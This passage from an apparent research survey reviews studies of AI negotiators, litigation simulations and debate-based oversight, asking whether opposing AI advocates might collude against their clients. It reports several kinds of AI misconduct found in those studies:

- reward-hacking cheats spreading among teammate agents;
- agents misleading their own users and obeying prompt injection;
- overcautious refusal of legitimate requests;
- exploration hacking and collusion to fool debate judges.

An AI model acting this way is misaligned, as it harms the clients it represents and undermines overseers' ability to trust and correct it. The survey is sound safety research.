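A pricing cartel benefits the sellers whose agents join it, so the experiments show that agents can cooperate with a rival, not that they are disloyal to those sellers. The same ability would be dangerous in agents acting as advocates if their rewards differed from their clients' interests.

Cooperation is harder to learn in disputes than in pricing, however, because each dispute differs from the last and advocates cannot see each other's effort. Sellers offer the same product day after day, and their prices are public. The agents that enforced high prices in Tran and Yu's experiments did so by copying a number from the price history, and advocates have no such number for effort.

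In one of their trading experiments, agents instructed to punish cheating could see only the total of all orders, including random ones from other traders. They often punished when nobody had cheated, and they cooperated less. In the forced-deviation test, they showed no clear reaction to real cheating.

Tran and Yu added a "reference price" to the prompts of 19 trained agents. Sixteen of them opened at exactly that price in at least 97% of sessions, and twelve then kept to it in at least 90% of all periods, abandoning the price they had learned. A dispute platform that tells both advocates that merchants paid an average of 50% of each claim last month might draw them toward that figure in the same way, whatever the evidence in their case.

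The opponents an advocate trains against may matter even more. Self-play on thousands of practice disputes could give an advocate a habit of offering half, regardless of how the other side behaves. Practice against opponents that retaliate could teach it not to press for more. In both cases the shopper with the torn jacket gets 40 dollars back, just as she would if the two advocates were enforcing a truce.

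The difference matters to an operator that wants to serve its clients better. If the other side is only following a habit, an advocate that starts to press strong claims will win more of them at once. If the other side enforces the truce, the same change will lead to a period of hard-fought disputes, and the operator may conclude that loyalty to its clients was a mistake. Researchers can easily tell these situations apart in pricing experiments, because a 10% price cut is clearly a break from cooperation. To test advocates, they would first have to define what counts as pressing harder.

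### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also learn from colleagues on their own side to break their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

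When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents running the same model worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results differed for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

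A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the work instead, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents seem to have taken the record both as permission to cheat and as an example of how to do it, so rejecting a cheat removed only the permission.

A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been approved. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was recorded as accepted. The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

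The agents in Vaid's experiments were teammates who shared a goal, and none of them lost when another copied a cheat. The cheating spread by imitation and required neither patience nor punishment, so it is not evidence that opposing advocates would collude. Also, all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

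The closest parallel is among the many copies of an advocate that work for one side. Suppose the shoppers' company keeps a shared log of past disputes and marks every quick settlement as a success, even when the advocate ignored good photographs. Other copies could learn this shortcut from the log. If the merchants' company keeps a similar log, advocates on both sides might start pressing their clients' claims less hard in the same month without reacting to each other. If one advocate then began to press its clients' claims again, the other side would not retaliate.

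## How faithfully AI negotiators serve the people they represent

Researchers have begun to test AI agents that negotiate for a client against someone with different interests. Many of these agents accept worse terms than their clients could have gotten, reveal private information or exceed their instructions. To an outsider, these failures can look like the truce between the refund advocates, because a client with good evidence gets too little in both cases.

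The shopper with the torn jacket might get 40 dollars for any of four reasons, only one of which is collusion. Each would require a different change for her to get more.

| Explanation | Why the shopper gets 40 dollars | What would get her more |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak bargaining** | Her agent doesn't make good use of her photographs | A more capable agent |
| **Manipulation** | The merchants' agent fools hers with a false deadline or a planted instruction | An opponent that doesn't use tricks |
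| **Agreeableness** | Training left her agent inclined to accept reasonable-sounding offers from anyone | An agent with different training |
| **Collusion** | Her agent goes easy because pressing would bring harder fights in later cases | An opponent her agent will never meet again |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, an agreeable agent is easier to manipulate. It is also hard to distinguish agreeableness from weak bargaining in a single settlement.

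### Stronger models got better prices

Project Deal, a staff market Anthropic ran in December 2025, shows the effect of weak bargaining on real people. Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded in the company's chat system without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterward the employees met and exchanged the goods.

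Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

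The participants did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Clients have little reason to complain about a weaker agent if they never see what a better one would have obtained.

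Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. This had no clear effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid or received, once Anthropic accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices. The result suggests that a client can't always fix a soft agent by telling it to be tough. But the participants were few, and they were colleagues trading small items, so the result may not hold where more is at stake.

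Agents can also do badly because they don't know what their client wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices chatted with agents for about five minutes, and the agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of books agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the participants, rather than because they traded badly. When it reran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

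Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests agents that schedule meetings and buy products for a user. It scores the value an agent obtains separately from the care it takes. The tested models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly every task but often obtained substantially less for users than they could have. Weak bargaining and agreeableness could each produce this result, since both let an agent close a deal too soon.

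### Judging agents by the duties they owe

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) judges negotiating agents by five duties that a human agent owes under American law. Loyalty means never agreeing to terms worse than the client's limit. Obedience means taking only steps the client has authorised, and asking before going further. Confidentiality means not revealing the client's private facts, weak points or limit. Candor means making no false statements, and diligence means using the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

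Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations, such as refunds, hospital bills and sales between individuals. Each has seven versions with different opponent tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The test gives the agent its client's limit, the price it may accept on its own, and the range between the two, where it must ask the client first. The agent has at most ten turns. In 30% of the situations, the client tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

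The opponent is a fixed program. After each refusal, it raises its offer part of the way toward its current maximum, and it accepts any proposal within that maximum. The maximum rises if the agent shows it relevant evidence, such as a receipt, and rises again if the agent escalates the complaint and there is someone to escalate to. Every agent faces the same program, so differences in the results come from the agents.

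Liu counted a scenario as a *faithful success* if the agent reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program that Liu wrote for comparison, using some inside knowledge of how the scenarios were built, scored 92%.

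The models made 13,755 agreements, and in 48% of them the agent breached at least one of the three duties. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful. The number of deals is therefore a rough guide to which model is better, but weak evidence of whether a particular client was well served.

Most models revealed the client's limit to the opponent far more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. Depending on the model, agents disclosed the limit in 2 to 80% of scenarios and agreed to terms beyond it in 1 to 26%. The best agents now available may do better, because Liu tested no leading commercial models and ran the tested models with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low.

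### What one sentence can cost

Liu measured how well an agent bargained by its *surplus*, the share of the possible gain that it won for its client:

surplus = (v − r) / (v\* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal, r is the client's reservation value, and v\* is the best value a faithful agent could have reached. Suppose the shopper would accept 20 dollars for the torn jacket and the best her agent could get is 70 dollars. A settlement of 55 dollars gives a surplus of 35/50, or 0.70. The usual 40 dollars gives 0.40, and 20 dollars gives 0.

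Liu's benchmark program had an average surplus of 0.70. Liu then ran it again with the same strategy plus one sentence that disclosed its client's reservation value (the worst terms the client would accept) to the opponent. The average surplus fell to 0.00. The opponent now offered exactly those terms and refused to move, so the client got them in every deal the program made.

This result occurs because Liu wrote the opponent to exploit a revealed limit completely. Liu notes that current language models often fail to do this, so the experiment measures the worst case. Liu also added a similar sentence to the first message of two language models. The surplus fell by about 0.3 in the scenarios where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not already revealed the limit. These models had less surplus to lose, since even the best of the 17 averaged 0.32, less than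 half of what the simple program achieved.

An agent can reveal its client's limit while sounding tough. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140, and the least she would accept was $145. Her agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree on a figure "at or above $145". She received a credit of $145.

### Tricks by the other side

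Four of the opponent's seven tactics changed only its wording, so any effect they had came from language. The most effective was *prompt injection*, in which the opponent's message contains an instruction meant to take control of the agent. In one example, the opponent sent a fake compliance check instructing AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and the agent sent both. Compared with a cooperative opponent, prompt injection raised the share of scenarios with a breach by 16 percentage points, and fishing for private information raised it by 4 points. False deadlines and invented rules had no clear effect.

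The other two hostile tactics also changed what the opponent was willing to offer and when. Very low offers reduced faithful success by 7 points, and false claims of a final offer reduced it by 9. When companies and other institutions made these false claims, they also said that no appeal was possible. An appeal was always possible, but agents tried to appeal in only 56% of these scenarios.

In Liu's test, the 17 models averaged a faithful success rate of only 38% against the cooperative opponent. Injection lowered the rate to 25%, so manipulation accounts for a minority of the failures.

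Commercial models also leak information and can be manipulated. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed the client's budget and lease constraints. When giving financial advice, the model changed its recommendations in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information on how much cash the client needed to keep available.

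Huang and colleagues then trained small models to reveal less of the client's private information. After the agent replied, a second model that could not see this information tried to infer it from the conversation. The agent's reward was its score for progress on the task minus half of a score for how much the second model had recovered. In single exchanges, leakage by the trained 8-billion-parameter models fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and their progress on the task improved by up to 11 points. This suggests that earlier training hadn't taught these models what to keep from an opponent.

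### Agents that help whoever they are talking to

Developers train most language models to be helpful to the person they are talking with, who in a negotiation is the opponent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) argues that agents give in under pressure for the same reason that chatbots flatter their users, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. In the paper's example, a used-car seller wants at least $12,000 and will walk away below $11,500. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the seller's agent reveals the $12,000. When the buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

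Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, contains 75 tasks. It covers five ways of failing a client, such as revealing a secret or giving in under pressure, and also penalises agents for refusing the client's reasonable requests. Without that penalty, an agent could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. Li works for Pine, whose consumer agent handles bills and refunds, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

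Of the 13 models tested, nine failed the client in fewer than 20% of trials, and one failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54 to 75% of trials, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. On the main set of tasks, these three leaked information in only 3% of trials. Language models are therefore not all agreeable, and an agent that is too guarded can serve its client as badly as one that is too agreeable.

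Telling the agent to be loyal did not reliably help. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one to treat the other side as a stranger whose claims the agent cannot verify. The rules made no clear overall difference to the nine better models, but the three that refused too much failed more often, on average in about 75% of trials with the rules and 60% without them. Liu gave the same rules to one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model breached fewer duties, but the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points.

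Li and Shi think that, for structural reasons, an agent can leak less only by refusing more. Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since their trained models leaked less and made more progress on the task. But the two studies did not measure refusals in the same way, so their findings may be compatible.

Li and Shi did not test whether sycophancy is the cause. They cite a more direct sign that training affects how firmly a model bargains, from Anthropic's account of two versions of Claude Opus. Training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour in Opus 4.7. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals, even without collusion.

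Some of an AI negotiator's softness may be deliberate. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. If both sides used a model trained to show such restraint, their negotiating record might look like a truce even though neither was reacting to the other.

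A friendly manner doesn't necessarily hurt the client. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Another model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth. Warmer agents reached more deals, and they earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues at once, where both sides can gain by trading concessions.

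Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents gained less on average. They may have conceded too much, but they may also have reached deals in difficult negotiations where there was little to gain, so the lower average doesn't prove that they were bad for the people they represented. Suppose a cold agent gains $20 in one negotiation and fails to reach a deal in another, while a warm agent gains $18 and $4. The warm agent averages $11 per deal and the cold agent $20, but the warm agent's clients gain $22 in total, $2 more than the cold agent's.

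### Agents that mislead their own clients

An advocate that colludes with its opponent has to get its client to accept a poor settlement, and might do so by misreporting what the other side is willing to offer. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found agents misreporting in this way, although their results do not point to collusion.

The study covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In each negotiation, the same model played both sides. In half of them, each agent worked only from a written description of its user's preferences. In the other half, one agent could consult a user, played by another model, who briefed the agent and had to approve the final deal. The user could not see the agents' messages to each other.

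Agents with an active user won 13.7% more on average. They made more offers (5.0 instead of 2.9) and made smaller concessions at a time. The gain depended on what the user told them. It disappeared when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". About half of it remained when the user briefed the agent at the start and then gave only that answer.

But in 14.3% of the games with an active user, the agent misled or improperly pressured that user at least once. Usually it misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. Less often, it claimed to have done something it had not or invented a reason to hurry. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another language model identified the misconduct by reading the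 transcripts.

Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its user's payout. If agents had misled their users to help the other side, the misled users should have ended up with less. Agents also made more false or unsupported statements to their opponents when they had a user. The share of games with misconduct toward the opponent rose from 2.6% to 5.5%, and longer negotiations accounted for only about a third of the increase.

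The behaviour looks more like unreliable reporting than a plan. It still occurred in 8.6% of games with the user who always left the decision to the agent. In one of those games, an agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the opponent's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Even with a correlation near zero, some users could have been talked into bad deals while others did well. The finding also matters for clients who hope to notice collusion, because those who cannot see the negotiation have only the agent's account of it.

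### Opponents who never meet again

Weak bargaining, manipulation and agreeableness are enough to explain the poor deals in these experiments. Collusion was also impossible in most of them, because the agents had no later cases in which an opponent could return a favour or retaliate.

In Liu's test, each model played each scenario once against a program that had no client to betray, so an agent that revealed the customer's $145 limit could not have done so to get better treatment next time. Each conversation in Li and Shi's study and each game in Pan and colleagues' study was also separate from the rest. This matters most for the games, where copies of the same model faced each other, much as two advocates from one developer might. If the copies had remembered earlier games, they could have developed a truce.

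Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their competition on Axelrod's tournament, where strategies could react to an opponent's earlier moves. They kept the round-robin format, but agents began each negotiation with only their entrant's instructions and standard information about the exercise, so they could not punish or reward an opponent for its behaviour in an earlier negotiation.

Huang and colleagues' agents faced the same opponent repeatedly during training, but the opponent never learned and the training scored each reply separately. So an agent could not have gained anything later by going easy on the opponent.

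Project Deal came closest to a repeated game, because all the agents shared one market and any pair could trade more than once. But the 69 agents formed 2,346 possible pairs and made only 186 deals in the version that counted, so few pairs can have had much history. Anthropic compared models and instructions but did not report whether agents treated familiar trading partners differently.

None of the agents in these experiments earned a fee for closing a case or had a reason to avoid the effort of a hard fight, so the experiments also left out the usual gap between an advocate's rewards and its client's interests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination among groups of Claude agents, suggests that current models can collude in some settings. But agents can collude without representing opposing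 clients, so this evidence doesn't show that they would sacrifice clients' interests to do it.

Studies have therefore not yet tested whether an AI advocate presses its client's case less hard against an opponent it has faced before and expects to face again. A direct test would give agents several hundred disputes in which the strength of each claim is known, and penalize them for pressing a claim. In one version, the same two agents would always meet and could read a record of their past disputes. In the other, opponents would change each time and there would be no record. Weak bargaining and agreeableness should harm clients about as much in both versions, while a truce should harm them more when the same agents keep meeting.

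A difference between the two versions could come from copying rather than a truce. Agents with a record might repeat earlier poor settlements without expecting retaliation, as Vaid's programming agents copied their teammates' cheating. A forced-deviation test, in which one agent is made to press harder, could distinguish the two explanations. Repeated dealing could also help clients, since an agent that has learned which of its opponent's claims are reliable can settle honest disputes sooner and contest dishonest ones.

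## Simulated litigation and debate before a judge

When a negotiation fails, the dispute may go to a judge or an arbitrator, who has to rely on what the two advocates present. Advocates that go easy on each other can also mislead the judge. Suppose the dispute over the torn jacket reaches an arbitrator. The shoppers' advocate has photographs of the tear, and the merchants' advocate has a packing video in which the jacket looks undamaged. If neither produces its evidence, the arbitrator sees only two conflicting claims and awards 40 dollars. The award is sensible given such a poor record, but it makes the advocates harder to blame because both clients know a neutral party ruled on their case.

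A judge cannot easily make up for what an advocate leaves out. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) concerns language models that predict criminal verdicts and lean toward finding the defendant guilty. Adding a lawyer agent reduces this bias. The agent looks for facts that might excuse the defendant, such as self-defence or a lack of intent, even when the prosecution's case seems flawless. If the agent stayed silent, the same judging model would be more likely to convict.

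### Agents that ran up each other's costs

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits between a plaintiff's agent and a defendant's agent. On each turn, an agent chooses one of 13 procedural moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions, offering to settle or doing nothing. Written rules determine what a move costs and which other moves it blocks. A bankruptcy filing, for example, can block motions and document requests for 60 turns. A simulated judge rules partly at random. The permissive judge has a grant rate of 65% and seldom imposes sanctions, while the strict judge has a grant rate of 35% and imposes them readily.

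Four kinds of policy, or ways of choosing moves, played against one another. The first followed rules that Badhe wrote by hand, and the second asked GPT-4o for each move. The third learned which tactic to use, such as delay, and then asked GPT-4o for a suitable move. The fourth used reinforcement learning to choose moves directly. With a settlement counted as half a win, the fourth policy had the highest win rate, 0.742. The policy that learned tactics scored 0.571, GPT-4o alone 0.433 and the hand-written rules 0.254.

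The win rates conflict with other results in the same paper. In Badhe's pairwise comparisons, the reinforcement-learning policy had an advantage only over the hand-written rules, and a rating fitted to the games scored these two policies about the same, below all the others. Badhe says the rating favours policies that suffer fewer severe losses, but the paper's formula depends only on which policy beats which.

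Badhe reports that the agents found lawful ways to burden each other, and reports no truce between them. In one case, an agent repeatedly requested documents, keeping each request moderate enough to avoid sanctions, and made settlement offers while its opponent's fees rose.

The reward largely dictated this behaviour. On each turn, the reinforcement-learning policy received

0.20 × (rise in opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (rise in own costs) − 0.01 × (rise in own burden),

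with a bonus or penalty of 5 points at the end, depending on who won. Suppose each agent makes a move that adds one unit to its opponent's burden and one unit to its own costs. Each then earns 0.18. If both do nothing, each earns 0. Leaving aside the final bonus, two agents with this reward would both profit from a fight and gain nothing from a truce, like Gilson and Mnookin's lawyers who bill by the hour.

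The training also gave the policy no chance to learn a truce. It played 300 simulated cases against the hand-written rules, which never changed and so could not learn to return a favour. Badhe then froze the policy for the tests. The policy's input was 13 numbers describing the current case, such as each side's budget and the judge's tendencies, and included nothing about how the opponent had behaved in earlier cases.

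Badhe also scored how much procedural pressure each policy applied. The two policies that learned averaged about 1, compared with about 24 for the hand-written rules and about 11 for GPT-4o, and they had higher win rates than both.

Other court simulations have aimed to produce better judgments or better lawyers. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 Chinese civil cases through five stages of a trial, with one model as judge and others as the parties, and scored how closely each judgment matched the real one. Compared with ruling on the written facts alone, the trial raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.35 points, depending on the judging model. Most scores were around 5. In a smaller test, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.00 when a weaker model summarised the earlier stages for the judge, so the quality of the judgment depends on how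 well the record preserves what the parties said.

Each of those cases was independent of the others, but in AgentCourt, an earlier simulation, lawyer agents improve by arguing against each other across repeated cases. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way for the agents to build up knowledge. A similar simulation could test whether lawyer agents press a familiar opponent less hard, but the AgentCourt research was about training them to argue better.

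### Debate with a zero-sum reward

Some AI researchers want to use opposing advocates to check AI systems. A person may be unable to tell whether a very capable system's answer is right, but may be able to follow an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge. Both agents see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

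In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

A complete case for Bali would have to cover every argument and every reply to it, which is far too much for a person to read. A debate follows only one path through these arguments, but each agent has a reason to choose the path that is worst for its opponent. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can win a debate of two statements if

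∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can make some statement to which Bob has no winning reply. Longer debates add further pairs of statements and replies.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players can settle very hard problems even if the judge can check only simple steps. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She gives a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong. She then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 30 divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's original count was right, Bob can never find a false claim to attack.

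Real debaters are imperfect, so the method depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the proof doesn't establish. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had agents compete to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debate differs from litigation in two ways. The debaters may both defend the same answer, so neither has to argue for something false. They also share a principal, the person who wants the answer. If both keep quiet about flaws in each other's arguments, they mislead that person.

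Irving and colleagues also considered debaters that remember earlier debates. They concluded that memory would not change the best way to play because the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed, which also means that they cannot both profit from colluding.

### How a penalty can reward silence

Well-meant rule changes can give debaters a shared interest. Suppose a debater has an even chance of winning and notices a flaw that is hard to explain. If it points out the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused and can't decide. If the judge isn't confused, the debater's chance of winning rises to 55%.

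If an undecided debate counts as half a win for each side, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.545, which is better than the 0.5 from keeping quiet. If the designer instead gives both debaters nothing for an undecided debate, to encourage clarity, pointing out the flaw is worth only 0.495, so the debater does better by keeping quiet.

Penalizing debaters for long debates has a similar effect. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each statement takes 0.01 points from each debater. Their combined score is 0.60 after 20 statements but 0.96 after two. Two debaters that meet repeatedly could therefore both gain by objecting less, just as the refund advocates gain by going easy. A rule that gives both debaters extra points when they agree on a good answer would also reward agreement on answers that only look good.

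### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

A zero-sum reward keeps two debaters opposed only if they are trying to win. Training could leave a system with a different goal, and two such systems might both do better by deceiving the judge together. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for building AI from many specialised systems, thinks designers can prevent this.

According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, act repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers could instead use many systems with different training and opposing roles, restrict communication between them, and have each handle one problem at a time with no record of earlier ones. With enough independent critics, a single one could expose a deception. Drexler claims only that some designs of this kind would work, so one that fails doesn't refute him.

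Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be extremely hard to control, replies that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. They could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't predict the systems well enough to take part. Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but doubts that current training methods can produce such a pair.

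Others in the dispute add that two systems with different goals may not be playing a zero-sum game. If people might switch both off, each could prefer an even chance of winning later to being switched off now. Copies of one model raise another problem, since they may act alike without communicating. Drexler would treat their answers as coming from a single source and rely on other systems to check them.

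Yudkowsky accepts that people might stop weaker systems from cooperating, but he doubts that those systems could protect the world from stronger ones. Nobody has tested his view or Drexler's on systems far more intelligent than people. Drexler's conditions are a useful guide for today's advocates, but not a comforting one, because the two advocates at the refund desk meet every day, may run the same model, and may share a log of past disputes.

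### Finding the objections a debater never makes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, look to the training process for protection. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research.

Suppose Bob says nothing about a certain kind of error and wins 40% of debates, but would win 70% by pointing it out. If Bob raises the objection even occasionally, training should make it more common and end the silence, so the silence can last only if Bob almost never raises it. Buhl and colleagues use the term *exploration hacking* for a model's avoidance of well-rewarded behaviour so that training won't reinforce it.

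Their safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that no untried strategy would have earned the debaters much more reward. Developers could provide this evidence without detecting a secret agreement or defining what counts as scheming.

One proposed check is to keep Alice as she is and train Bob further. If Alice's reward falls sharply, Bob has found arguments that the earlier training missed. If it hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues take this as evidence that Alice was not holding back. But the extra training can reveal a missing objection only if Bob tries it, so Bob could still pass the check by deliberately avoiding it. Another proposal is to give a trusted model many attempts at the same task and see how much its best attempt improves on a typical one. This gives a rough minimum for what a debater should be able to find.

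Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to obtain these guarantees, and they expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) shows that language models can hold back exploration during training in some settings, and names colluding debaters as a future risk. Exploration can also fail without any strategic intent, as it did when Tran and Yu's pricing agents hardly ever tried a price war and so never learned to start one.

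The argument also depends on the reward. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad. If the refund advocates earn a fee for each quick settlement, thorough exploration could help them find a truce sooner.

The judge is another possible weak point. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a model would imitate their judgments. Buhl and colleagues warn that this model might misrepresent those judgments, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They hope to show that the judging model isn't capable of doing so, but are unsure whether that argument would hold for a sufficiently capable model.

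### Training a critic that stops conceding

Google DeepMind has since trained models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems with checkable answers. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it, and learned from both roles. A weaker model, which stayed unchanged throughout, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against.

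Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and did not decline afterward. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and her peak without Bob.

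Bob's behaviour bears most directly on silence. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by late training he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because he earned more reward by attacking them. Two copies of one model therefore became more combative under opposed rewards rather than settling into a truce, though they had no record of earlier debates through which to develop one.

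The reward also overrode instructions to mislead. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training raised her accuracy to about the usual peak. The researchers consider this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to train away than a goal a model has learned.

The main problem was that Bob was too adversarial. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer criticisms, and the judge sided with him on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then penalised only the length beyond a limit of 50 to 150 words, so Bob gained nothing by writing less than the limit. He still quibbled over the wording of problems, and with a weaker judge he invented quotations from Alice's solution. In that setting, letting Alice reply improved both her accuracy and the judge's decisions.

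Early experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob. This is consistent with draws weakening the incentive to object, but Kenton and colleagues do not report whether the debaters objected less.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate is reliable only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They write that models that were already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". Debate training is meant to start before models collude and to keep collusion from developing.

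They accept that Bob may lie, comparing him to a highly motivated defence lawyer, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. A dispute platform can't accept lying, because the result of the debate itself binds both the shopper and the merchant, and an advocate that invents quotations does real damage.

### When collaboration catches more errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, found that competition between debaters can worsen a judge's decisions. They asked pairs of language models to help a judge decide whether another model's answer contained an error. The debaters either competed to win or collaborated by filling in what the other had missed, quoting evidence, and pointing out possible weaknesses in their own claims.

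Chen, Niu and colleagues scored error detection by combining the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, giving more weight to errors caught. On answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.2 working alone. When it debated Llama-3.1-70B and also served as judge, the average fell to 57.3 if the debate was competitive and rose to 86.3 if it was collaborative. Competing debaters misstated the task, sounded overconfident and drew attention to side issues.

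The collaborative judge achieved part of this by raising more alarms. On one of the three tasks, writing mathematics problems, the published scores imply that it caught every error but about 36% of its alarms were false. The competitive judge caught about 66% of the errors, and about 32% of its alarms were false.

This conflicts less with DeepMind's findings than it appears to. Chen, Niu and colleagues prompted existing models without further training, whereas the benefits DeepMind found emerged during training. Chen, Niu and colleagues also made their competitive debaters defend different answers, so one debater was always wrong. Irving and colleagues had let both debaters defend the same answer, partly to avoid this problem.

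Collaboration works only if both debaters want the judge to reach the right answer, and the collaboration paper's mathematical argument assumes they do. Two advocates that save money by withholding evidence could follow the same collaborative procedure and leave out the same evidence. A designer therefore has to choose between competition, which encourages exaggeration, and collaboration, which gives little protection if the debaters share an interest in misleading the judge.

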